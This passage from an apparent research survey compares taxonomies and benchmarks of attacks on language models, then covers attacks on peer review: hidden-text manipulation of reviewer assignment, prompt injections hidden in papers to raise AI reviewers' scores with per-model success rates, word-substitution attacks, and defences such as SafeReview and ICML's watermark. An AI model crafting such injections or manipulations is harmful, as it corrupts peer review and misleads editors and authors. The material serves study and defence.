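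Other surveys widened the subject to security and privacy in general. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (Yao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) includes data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data, and training data extraction, where an attacker gets a model to reveal text it was trained on. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2024) covers jailbreaks, data poisoning and leaks of personal information, along with risks in transport, education and healthcare. These attacks have little in common with word substitution, since poisoning happens before anyone uses the model and a leak can do harm even if everything the model writes is true.

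The surveys also disagree about what causes prompt injection. Yao and colleagues group it with weaknesses that are not inherent in the AI model, such as remote code execution, where an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, trace it to the model itself, because models don't reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the text they should only read. If Damianakis and Psounis are right, developers can limit the damage by restricting what the surrounding software allows, but this won't remove the weakness.

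### How the surveys gathered their papers

Zhang and colleagues took papers from seven leading conferences and added preprints that they considered good and original. Preprints more than a year old also needed more than five citations. Shaw and colleagues searched three databases for work published from 2018 to 2024 and left out preprints with fewer than 50 citations. They acknowledge that they did not search for synonyms of "natural language processing", such as "text mining". A citation threshold removes some weak papers, but it also removes many recent ones, which have had little time to be cited.

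Yao and colleagues collected 281 papers through Google Scholar and sorted them into 83 "good" papers that use language models to improve security, 54 "bad" ones that use them for attacks, and 144 "ugly" ones about the models' own weaknesses. They conclude from the first two numbers that language models help security more than they harm it. But the counts only reflect what researchers chose to write about, and don't measure how much damage the attacks do or how much the defences prevent.

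Iyer and colleagues automated most of the work. They took their 932 papers from a public database run by Promptfoo and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every attack that works through the input of a finished model. It found 6,366 mentions in 863 papers. After merging different names for the same attack, the researchers had 2,521 distinct attacks, which they sorted into a taxonomy of 507 types. Of these types, 106 did not appear in any of the papers. The researchers added them from other literature or by working out what an attacker could do.

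| Category | Mentions | Papers | Distinct attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaking | 2,869 | 712 | 1,350 |
| Prompt injection | 472 | 192 | 267 |
| Service disruption | 134 | 49 | 103 |
| Information disclosure | 101 | 55 | 84 |
| Interference with how the model picks words | 82 | 44 | 62 |

Jailbreaking accounts for 78% of the mentions in the table. A paper can count in several rows, and another 2,465 mentions concern methods for finding attacks. A well-known attack counts again whenever another paper mentions it. GCG, the string search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, appears in 376 of the papers under 29 different names, which could have been counted as 29 separate attacks if they had not been merged.

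The extraction was fairly accurate. In a spot check, Gemini found 76 of 85 attacks and invented none, though it tended to miss the less familiar ones. People who checked 200 of its classifications agreed with 92% of them.

The choice of papers is a bigger concern, because Promptfoo doesn't publish its criteria for including them. Iyer and colleagues checked their collection for 26 relevant attack papers from another survey and found only eight, although their taxonomy already included the techniques from the other 18. They argue that if the database favours well-studied topics, the neglected ones must be even more neglected than their figures suggest. The opposite seems more likely, because a database with too many jailbreak papers would understate other topics' share of the literature.

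Damianakis and Psounis counted attack texts instead of papers. They merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 prompt injections and had a language model label 8,663 of them using their taxonomy, PIAtlas. One of the two authors labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets agreed closely, with an F1 score of 0.97 for the main classes. This shows that the model applied the taxonomy much as its designers intended, but not whether outsiders would apply it the same way.

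### What benchmarks leave out

Iyer and colleagues used their taxonomy to check which attacks the standard tests cover. The four rows of their grid are the attacker's goals: harmful output, control of the model's tools, private data, or disruption of the service. The six columns are ways to get past the defences, such as persuasion or disguising the text.

They placed three benchmarks on this grid. HarmBench tests jailbreaks with 18 attack methods and 510 harmful behaviours. InjecAgent, with 1,054 cases, and AgentDojo, with 629, test prompt injection against agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email. Together, the three cover six of the 24 cells, two of them only partly. Three other jailbreak benchmarks added no new cells.

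None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption, although one published attack made a model generate 46 times as much text as usual, which wastes the operator's time and money. None tests attacks on a model's internal workings either. One such attack succeeded on 96% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 69% for GCG on the same set.

InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy the same two cells in Iyer and colleagues' table, although they say that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common. Only HarmBench tests a separate area. Their figure of 25% coverage depends on counting every cell equally, even though one cell contains 125 types of attack, another contains one, and five contain none. If every type of attack counts equally, the benchmarks cover about 80%. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of attack types reflects how much researchers have studied an area,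 not how dangerous it is. Their objection is fair, but counting cells doesn't measure danger either.

PIAtlas reveals different gaps. Damianakis and Psounis treat the attacker's request as fixed and define six classes, one for each other thing the attacker can change in the injected text to make the model comply. The table shows how often each class occurs in texts from 13 benchmarks and in a sample from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people tried to trick a simulated email assistant protected by several defences.

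| What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| The apparent source of the text | 35% | 76% |
| How easily a filter can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| The reason given for complying | 29% | 67% |
| The situation or role described | 14% | 4% |
| The form demanded of the response | 8% | 12% |

Disguised text was far more common in attacks by people facing real defences than it is in the benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that benchmarks should include more disguised attacks, along with attacks by people who can adapt to a defence. But the percentages show what attackers tried, and only about 2% of the entries in this contest and a similar one succeeded.

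InjecAgent and AgentDojo are in the same cells of Iyer and colleagues' grid, but InjecAgent uses two of the six classes in PIAtlas and AgentDojo uses four. A developer who relied on the grid alone might think one benchmark could replace the other.

The audit by Iyer and colleagues did not include AdvGLUE, the 2021 collection of altered texts, and no row in the grid is specifically about wrong answers.

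### Where TextFooler fits

Another survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), sorts attacks by the attacker's main objective. It covers only models that accept at least two kinds of input, such as text and images.

TextFooler, the synonym attack from 2019, shows how much these schemes differ. In the table, the rows for Roth and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues give their own classifications of it, and the other rows apply each survey's definitions to it.

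| Survey | Attacks sorted by | Place of TextFooler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Access, then method | Black-box attack that edits words |
| Roth and colleagues | Component | Substitutes from an embedding, importance ranking, constraints on meaning |
| Goyal and colleagues | Size of edit | Word-level, based on importance |
| Shayegani and colleagues | Kind of system | Earlier attacks on language processing |
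| Yao and colleagues | Source of the weakness | Weakness inherent in the model |
| Shaw and colleagues | Size of edit | Word-level |
| Jain and colleagues | Attacker's objective | Outside the survey, because the target reads only text |
| Iyer and colleagues | Attacker's target and the defence bypassed | No clear place; service disruption is closest |
| Xu and colleagues | Mechanism of the jailbreak | Outside the survey, because the target has no refusals to overcome |
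| Damianakis and Psounis | Construction of the injected text | Outside the survey, because the text contains no instruction |

Functional degradation, a kind of service disruption, is the category in Iyer and colleagues' grid that comes closest to including TextFooler. Their example is distracting a model with irrelevant material, which resembles Jia and Liang's 2017 attack. Rewording spam until a language model labels it harmless would be hard to place anywhere else in the grid.

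Word substitution has shrunk from a large part of the subject to a small one. A 2021 survey dealt entirely with attacks that modify words and characters, while Shayegani and colleagues' 2023 survey gave them about a page. The nearest equivalent in PIAtlas is "rewording", one of 34 techniques, which covers only reworded instructions to the model.

Researchers still work on word substitution, and several new attacks appeared in 2026. Its share of the research fell because the field grew as language models began to refuse requests, read web pages and use tools. Attacks that aim to cause wrong answers remain common against models that process images. Jain and colleagues describe 65 studies in detail, 58 of which involve images or video. Of the 65, 20 attack the correctness of the model's output and 21 attack its safety rules.

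### Success rates that can't be compared

Shaw and colleagues say the lack of standard measures and benchmarks is a major problem for comparing defences. Their own experiment illustrates the problem, because its result can't be compared with TextFooler's. They report that accuracy fell by 30% under attacks they call gradient-based, but they made the changes by adding spelling mistakes, splitting words and altering text at random, without searching for the most damaging edits.

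Jailbreak research has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and counted 20 that evaluated attacks only by success rate. They then ran 13 attacks on ten models and found that the success rate depended heavily on the target model. One attack, LLM-Adaptive, succeeded in 99% of attempts against DeepSeek-v3 and in none against OpenAI's o1-mini. An average over the ten models would therefore depend on which models the researchers chose.

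Xu and colleagues propose several more measures, including stability, the standard deviation of an attack's success. The ReNeLLM attack had the highest average success rate, 67%, but was also the least stable, so a single test of it could be misleading. Stability means little without the success rate, because an attack that always fails has a standard deviation of zero, the same as one that always works.

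### Overlapping categories and ageing results

Surveys can use the same term for different things. Goyal et al. and Shayegani et al. describe black-box attackers as building a copy of the target model and attacking the copy. TextFooler is a black-box attack in the usual sense, but it queries the target directly instead of building a copy. Goyal et al. also associate importance-based attacks with attention scores, which are weights inside the model. TextFooler has no access to those weights, so it ranks words by the effect of deleting them.

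The surveys also disagree about defences. Shaw and colleagues describe SmoothLLM as a form of adversarial training, while Xu and colleagues list it as a filter that needs no training and runs while the model is in use. These descriptions imply opposite answers about how much computation SmoothLLM adds when the model is running.

The three newest schemes for attacks on text classify GCG differently. Xu and colleagues group it with attacks that use signals from inside the model, such as gradients. Iyer and colleagues list it as a method for generating attacks and classify the strings it produces as disguised text. Damianakis and Psounis classify only the string, not the search that produces it. All three choices are reasonable, but their differences make the surveys' counts difficult to combine.

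Some categories overlap because a single attack can combine several methods. Xu and colleagues give each jailbreak one category, based on its main mechanism. A version of TextFooler adapted for jailbreaking would make small text edits and use the model's scores, so it could go under either category. Damianakis and Psounis allow several labels per attack, and the typical benchmark text in their collection is labeled with two classes and three techniques.

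They also compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier schemes, which had 1,488 categories in total. About half of these, 779, matched at least one of the six classes. The rest described other things, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model, and none required a seventh class. This is some evidence that the six classes are broad enough, although the same people designed the classes and did the matching.

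All these results go out of date quickly. LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91% of the time against the four oldest or smallest models that Xu and colleagues tested, but at most 5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from 2025. Those two models were out of date by late 2026. The literature is also growing fast, and about a third of the papers that Iyer and colleagues cover came from the first half of 2026.

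Categories may last longer than success rates, but they also need revision. Damianakis and Psounis will add a class to PIAtlas only if an attack works in a way that no existing class covers, requires a different kind of defence, and appears in at least three independent sources or incidents. Under that rule, a new kind of attack would have no class of its own until it appeared in a third independent source or incident.

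## 2019–2026: peer review as a target, from reviewer assignment to hidden instructions

In peer review, researchers in the same field judge a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and the largest receive too many papers for their organisers to handle by hand. AAAI, a major AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. It needed over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the reviewing, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). Organisers use software to match papers with reviewers, and some now use language models to screen papers first. Reviewers also use language models to help them read papers or to write whole reviews.

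Authors can gain from influencing each step. Influencing the match can get them a sympathetic reviewer or keep a strict one away. Influencing an AI reviewer, a language model that reviews and scores papers, can raise the score without improving the research. Authors are also well placed to attack because they write the entire input and usually submit it as a PDF, where the text that software extracts can differ from the text on the page.

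### Attacks on reviewer assignment

Researchers attacked the software that matches papers to reviewers before anyone used language models as reviewers. In *PDF Mirage* (2017), Markwood, Shen and colleagues built PDFs that showed people one text and gave software another. An author could collude with a reviewer by hiding text that steered the paper to that reviewer. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites 2019 work by Tran and Jaiswal as another early attack on automated paper processing.

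Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023), in *No more Reviewer #2*, attacked the matching with a mixture of hidden and visible edits. The most widely used matching system is not public, so they chose Autobid, an open-source program that follows the same design. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, used Autobid in 2017 and 2018. It works as follows:

1. Extract the text from the PDF, drop stop words, reduce the other words to their stems and count them.
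2. Use a topic model to turn the counts into shares of topics. The model has learned each topic from words that tend to occur together.
3. Do the same for each reviewer's own publications and compute a score for every pair of reviewer and paper.
4. Assign reviewers so that the total score is as high as possible, within limits on reviewers per paper and papers per reviewer.

The score in the third step is

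b = Γ(A) · Γ(x)

where x holds the paper's word counts, A holds the reviewer's, and Γ turns counts into topic shares. Suppose there are three topics: cryptography, malware and privacy. An invented paper has shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Reviewer 1, a cryptographer, has 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and Reviewer 2, who studies malware, has 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Reviewer 1 scores 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.49 and Reviewer 2 scores 0.34. If the author shifts the paper's shares to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the scores become 0.39 and 0.44, and Reviewer 2 moves ahead.

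Shifting the shares is hard because the topic model gives little weight to any single word and offers no gradient to follow. Reviewers also share topics, so an edit that attracts one reviewer may also attract a rival. The attack therefore alternates between two steps. It first uses beam search to look for word counts x + δ that would produce the desired reviewers. The search limits both the total number of changes in δ and the change in any single word's count, so that no word appears suspiciously often.

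The attack then edits the paper's source file to approach those counts. It can swap in synonyms, add generated sentences or insert text that readers don't see. A sentence added for one word also adds others, so the program recounts the words and resumes the search from there, until the paper gets the intended reviewers.

Eisenhofer and colleagues simulated the security conference with its 165 reviewers and 32 real papers. With full access to the matching system, they could remove any reviewer it had first assigned or choose the whole set. They then tried the attack without access, using only public knowledge such as the committee's membership and relying on the attack to transfer to the real system. This succeeded in up to 90% of attempts to get a particular reviewer and 81% of attempts to avoid one.

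The simulation assumed that each paper gets its highest-scoring reviewers, which made the attack somewhat easier than at a real conference, where papers compete for the same reviewers. The researchers warned the operators of reviewing systems, but BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, says that nobody can yet solve the underlying problem.

Many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, so a reviewer can cheat by bidding high on a friend's paper. *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks* (2021) found realistic assignment systems very vulnerable to this. It proposed a system that uses bids to train a model of each reviewer's preferences, so a single odd bid no longer directly decides an assignment.

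### How much reviewing AI does

AAAI's 2026 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The AI system checked each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then criticised and revised its own draft. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day, for under $1 each.

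The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers, which limited what an author could gain by manipulating these reviews. But the senior committee members who decided which papers went forward could read them. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, most strongly on finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and dwelt more on minor issues. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior members who answered said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

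Reviewers also use AI on their own initiative. ICLR, another large AI conference, received 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers for 2026. A detection program classified 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues checked the program's labels when they analysed the reviews, but the figure is still an estimate. Unlike AAAI's AI-generated reviews, these include scores, so manipulating one could directly affect a paper's average score.

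NeurIPS, another large AI conference, ran an experiment in 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigned participating reviewers to work without AI, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and more structured guidance.

### AI reviews compared with expert ones

King and Worthington (October 2026) reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts. They used 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the human and AI reviews without knowing which was which.

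In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one in every pair, and three former journal editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

An AI judge may favor AI reviews for their style, so King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, they also ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same review won both times. When the judge was also given the paper, it still chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. The evidence from human judges is more limited, because the editors' 30 judgments covered only ten pairs.

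The study assessed reviews as feedback for improving a draft. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard, so the comparison provides little evidence about decisions to accept or reject papers. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers or examine what would happen if many journals switched to AI.

Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers based on GPT-5.1 and Claude assess 60 of the ICLR papers, then measured how similar the reviews were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The average similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.81 for human reviews and 0.88 for AI ones. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike, at 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.55 for Claude, compared with 0.47 for human reviews. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of the papers, while the most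 common phrases in the real ICLR reviews each appeared for fewer than 1%.

This lost diversity matters because conferences ask several people to read a paper in the hope that they will notice different things. The effect was much smaller among the real ICLR reviews, where average similarity across papers was 0.486 for those classified as fully AI-generated and 0.467 for the rest. Real reviewers use various models and prompts, which may preserve some variety. Embeddings also respond to style, so part of the similarity may come from wording rather than content.

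The AI scores correlated weakly with human scores (0.15) but more strongly with each other (0.49). They were also higher, averaging 7.3 for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. The 0.15 appears to come from the 60-paper test, in which case the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. Human reviewers also often disagree with each other, which limits how closely any reviewer's scores can match theirs.

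A larger comparison used 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score 71% of the time. Some of this gap may arise because a typical paper had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise.

The two studies are compatible, since an AI review can be more useful to an author than an expert's even if AI reviewers repeat one another and their scores predict acceptance poorly. The agreement between AI reviewers probably helps an attacker, because an edit that raises one reviewer's score may well raise the others'.

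King and Worthington propose that journals publish an official review prompt. Authors could revise a paper until the AI review contained few objections, then submit the final review with the paper. Turner describes a safeguard in which the editor runs a second AI review with a private prompt. Without this second review, an author could query a close copy of the target as many times as they liked.

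### Instructions hidden in papers

An author can also attack an AI reviewer with prompt injection by hiding an instruction in the paper. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, credit Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) with showing that hidden instructions can change both an AI reviewer's scores and its detailed comments. Ye, Pang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers were 4.5 times as likely as human reviewers to repeat limitations that the authors had already admitted.

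Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences. Each model reviewed every paper twice, once as submitted and once with a hidden request for a positive review. The table covers six of the models. It shows how many of the papers that scored below 8 out of 10 as submitted reached 8 or more with the hidden request.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
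| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

How easily a model could be manipulated depended more on its developer than on its age. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came out in May 2026, two months after GPT-5.4, and was far easier to manipulate. The wording of the instruction also made a large difference when Li and colleagues varied it on Gemini 3 Flash.

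The percentages can exaggerate the effect on a whole conference. Without the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash scored only 13.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, so the instruction raised about 8% of all the papers to 8 or higher. Li and colleagues also had no second set of reviews of the unaltered papers, so some of the smallest increases may be random variation.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a review system that was good at spotting contradictions they had planted in papers, but they found that it could still be manipulated.

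Authors have tried hidden instructions on real reviewers. In November 2026, Taylor & Francis confirmed that it had retracted a *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* paper containing such instructions. The publisher found a breach of its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

Retraction Watch's *Prompts for AI reviewers make their way into published papers* (2026) describes an apparently separate case. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found an instruction inside a figure in a preprint, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. He found it by searching the file for a word common in such instructions. The journal version didn't include the instruction. Neither discovery shows that an AI reviewer read the instruction or that it changed a decision.

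### Comparing the page with the file

Most hidden instructions depend on a difference between the text in the file and the text displayed on the page. Software can remove that difference by converting each page to an image and reading it with optical character recognition (OCR), which recovers only the displayed text. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend this for reviewer assignment. Software can also compare the OCR text with the text extracted from the file, since a mismatch can expose attempted manipulation.

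OCR can misread equations and tables, so a person would have to check the mismatches. The method would also miss edits that readers can see, such as the synonyms and generated sentences in the attack on reviewer assignment, the word substitutions that researchers tried on AI reviewers in 2025, and the rewriting that Baumann and colleagues used to raise papers' AI scores.

The safeguard also fails if the model still receives the original file. AAAI's system converted every paper with an OCR tool but gave the model both the converted text and the PDF, so the conversion alone may not have kept hidden text out.

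### Training a reviewer to ignore instructions

In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained the AI reviewer itself to resist attacks. They first added simple hidden instructions to 100 ICLR papers, which raised the average rating across five AI reviewers from 5.72 to 7.33. DeepReviewer, an open model, resisted best, with its ratings rising by only 0.31, and they chose it as the model to train.

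SafeReview trains an attacker and a defender in turn:

1. The attacker, a small language model, reads a paper and writes eight different sets of instructions to hide in it.
2. DeepReviewer rates the paper with each set and without any. The attacker's reward is the increase in the rating.
3. Training makes the attacker more likely to write instructions that did better than the average of the eight, and less likely to write those that did worse.
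4. The improved attacker writes new instructions for the training papers.
5. DeepReviewer reviews each paper with and without them. It then learns that, when it sees the altered paper, it should prefer the review it wrote of the clean one.
6. The attacker trains against the new defender, and the process repeats.

The defender is trained only to be consistent, so if it misjudged the clean paper, it learns to misjudge the altered one in the same way.

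Xin and colleagues trained on 500 NeurIPS papers and tested on 1,286 from ICLR. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of papers deserving rejection that the reviewer would have accepted. The second is the share of papers deserving acceptance that it would have rejected. "One round" refers to a defender that trained against a single version of the attacker.

| Attacker | No defence | One round | SafeReview |
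| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.1% / 45.9% | – | 29.5% / 36.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% / 25.9% | 40.5% / 37.5% | 38.2% / 33.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.4% / 14.7% | 46.6% / 28.2% | 45.3% / 21.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.6% / 29.5% | 40.6% / 30.4% | 37.0% / 34.4% |

SafeReview reduced wrongful acceptances by 6 to 11 percentage points. Against the two Qwen attackers, a single round of training achieved most of this reduction. The strongest attacker still got 45.3% of the weak papers accepted, compared with 29.5% without an attack. Training ends with the defender's turn, so a new attacker trained against the finished defender might do better.

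Another defence told the reviewer in its prompt to disregard injected instructions, but 43.6% of weak papers were still accepted. PromptGuard, a small model that detects injections, cut that share to 10.6%, but only by flagging so many papers that 88.1% of the good ones were rejected too.

DeepReviewer gives each paper four ratings, and the attacks pushed them closer together. In 140 cases that SafeReview later corrected, the typical standard deviation of the four ratings fell from 0.88 to 0.09. Usually all four became a 6, just enough for acceptance. A conference could treat sudden agreement as a warning sign, but AI reviewers already tend to agree, so it would need to know how much agreement is normal.

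The attacks also worked on commercial models, which conferences can't retrain in this way. Instructions from an attacker trained on DeepReviewer raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of wrongful acceptances from 24.5% to 86.2%, and GPT-5.4's from 32.7% to 51.6%. GPT-5.4 had almost always resisted Li and colleagues' fixed instruction, so testing a model with one simple instruction can make it look safer than it is.

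### Rules for authors and for reviewers

Conferences have also banned hidden instructions. ICML, another major AI conference, lets authors use language models to help write their papers but rejects without review any paper that contains a prompt injection. ICLR classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct.

Conferences set separate rules for reviewers, and these vary more. ICLR lets reviewers use language models if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result, while NeurIPS prohibited using them for core reviewing tasks in 2025. ICML adopted two policies for 2026. Policy A banned any use of language models by reviewers, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. ICML did not assign Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B.

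The organisers put hidden instructions of their own into the papers to catch reviewers who broke Policy A. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added text that human readers couldn't see, telling a language model to include both phrases in its review. The probability of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged review.

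The ICML organisers found 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. ICML requires a nominated reviewer for each paper and warns that reviewers who fail in their duties may have their own papers rejected. Of the 506, 398 were nominated reviewers for papers still under consideration, and the conference rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections were for the reviewers' conduct, and the organisers did not accuse these authors of hiding prompts.

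The true number of violations was probably higher. The watermark's existence was public for almost all of the review period, and reviewers could remove it, reword the output or type their own summary of the paper into a chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless cases, where someone gives the PDF to a language model and pastes in the result.

The watermark also relies on models following hidden instructions, which SafeReview is designed to prevent. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the organisers' hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. If developers train models to ignore hidden text, or reviewers' tools read only the page image, the watermark will catch fewer reviewers.

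## 2025: word-substitution attacks tried on AI reviewers

*Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attacks designed for small classifiers also work on AI reviewers. The attacker in these tests changes letters, words or sentences that anyone can read, without hiding text or giving the model instructions.

They attacked GPT-4o, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini and two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1. The papers were ICLR submissions, 427 from the PeerRead collection and 523 from AgentReview. They prompted each model to write a short review and give eight whole-number scores from 1 to 10, for overall quality, substance, appropriateness, comparison with other work, soundness, originality, clarity and impact.

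The AI reviews of unaltered papers compared reasonably well with human ones. Lin and colleagues had students rank each AI review alongside three human reviews of the same paper. The students ranked GPT-4o-mini's review first for insight 55% of the time and GPT-4o's 17% of the time. Random ranking would put each first 25% of the time.

### Finding passages to edit

TextFooler's ranking takes one query per word, so ranking the words in an 8,000-word paper would require submitting the whole paper 8,000 times. To narrow the search, Lin and colleagues first ask the model to review the unaltered paper. They then look for passages whose wording also appears in the review, assuming the model paid most attention to those.

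Lin and colleagues find the shared wording by computing the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of items that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if other items come between them. Suppose a paper contains the sentence "We propose a sparse attention method that halves training time" and the review contains "The authors propose a new sparse attention method but test it on one dataset". The longest common subsequence is "propose a sparse attention method", so the attacker may edit those words. For attacks on single characters, the items are characters. For attacks on sentences, they match words and then take the whole sentence around each match.

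Shared wording is only rough evidence of attention. Reviews usually summarise the paper, so many matches probably come from the summary. If the review criticises an experiment in different words from the paper's, the matching can miss the passage that lowered the score.

### Raising a total instead of flipping a label

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, but a review has no single correct label to move away from. Lin and colleagues add up the eight scores instead and search for the altered paper with the largest gain:

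x* = the x′ in A(x) with the largest S(x′) − S(x)

Here x is the original paper, A(x) is the set of altered versions that the attack tries, and S is the sum of the eight scores, so S can range from 8 to 80. An attack counts as successful if S rises by at least one point. The attacker sees the scores after every query, so these are score-based attacks.

They used DeepWordBug's misspellings, the word swaps of TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and StyleAdv's sentence rewriting, here in the style of the Bible. They also used PuncAttack, published in 2023, which inserts punctuation marks into words. All except StyleAdv use greedy search with word importance ranking and edit only the 50 most important words. TextFooler and BERT-Attack try at most 15 substitutes for each word. StyleAdv tries the matched sentences without ranking them.

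The table shows the results on AgentReview. Each cell gives the success rate and the average gain in the summed score.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWordBug | 87%, +3.44 | 90%, +4.41 | 81%, +2.56 | 91%, +3.55 | 43–55 |
| PuncAttack | 85%, +3.44 | 87%, +4.05 | 77%, +2.52 | 87%, +3.59 | 51–69 |
| TextFooler | 89%, +3.77 | 92%, +4.71 | 85%, +2.98 | 91%, +3.94 | 47–58 |
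| BERT-Attack | 87%, +3.59 | 89%, +4.65 | 71%, +2.36 | 90%, +4.17 | 54–66 |
| StyleAdv | 89%, +3.62 | 92%, +4.73 | 82%, +2.87 | 92%, +3.97 | 25–32 |

The results on PeerRead were similar, with success rates of 70% to 95% and average gains of 2.35 to 4.61 points.

These gains are small for a sum of eight scores. In one example from Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's scores for an unaltered paper add up to 56. A typical attack would raise that total to about 60, a gain of less than half a point per score. The researchers don't report how often the overall score rose, or how often a paper would have moved from rejection to acceptance.

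They also counted positive and negative comments in the reviews and concluded that the attacks suppressed criticism. On AgentReview, they report 0.2 to 2.3 fewer negative comments per review. The PeerRead figures are harder to interpret because the change for GPT-4o has the opposite sign to the change for the other three models.

### Whether readers notice the edits

Lin and colleagues recruited 31 master's and PhD students who knew the field. In the first task, the students saw a clean paper and an altered one and had to say which was altered. In the second, they saw only an altered paper, learned which attack had produced it, and tried to find the altered paragraph. In both tasks, they could answer that they couldn't tell.

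| Attack | Identified the altered paper | Couldn't tell | Found the paragraph | Couldn't tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWordBug | 62% | 55% | 96% | 14% |
| PuncAttack | 88% | 41% | 69% | 10% |
| TextFooler | 63% | 45% | 26% | 7% |
| BERT-Attack | 50% | 72% | 8% | 10% |
| StyleAdv | 73% | 24% | 21% | 34% |

Some of these pairs add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy figures probably leave out people who couldn't tell. All ten pairs fit 29 responses counted this way. If that is right, 21 of 29 students couldn't tell which paper BERT-Attack had altered, and four of the other eight chose correctly. Eight answers are too few to show that people do no better than chance, but the edits seem hard to notice, since 21 students couldn't tell.

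Misspellings were also hard to notice at first, but once students knew what to look for, 96% of those who gave an answer found the right paragraph. Word swaps remained hard to find. A real reviewer would have no clean copy or warning, so might miss the edits even more easily. But the study didn't test whether the altered passages kept their meaning.

### The highest of many scores

The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, so the same paper could get different scores on different runs. The search queries the model dozens of times and keeps the altered version with the highest total score, so some of that version's advantage may be luck.

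Suppose a model's total for an unaltered paper averages 56, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the totals follow a normal distribution. The attacker submits exactly the same file 50 times and keeps the highest total. For n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected highest value is:

E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

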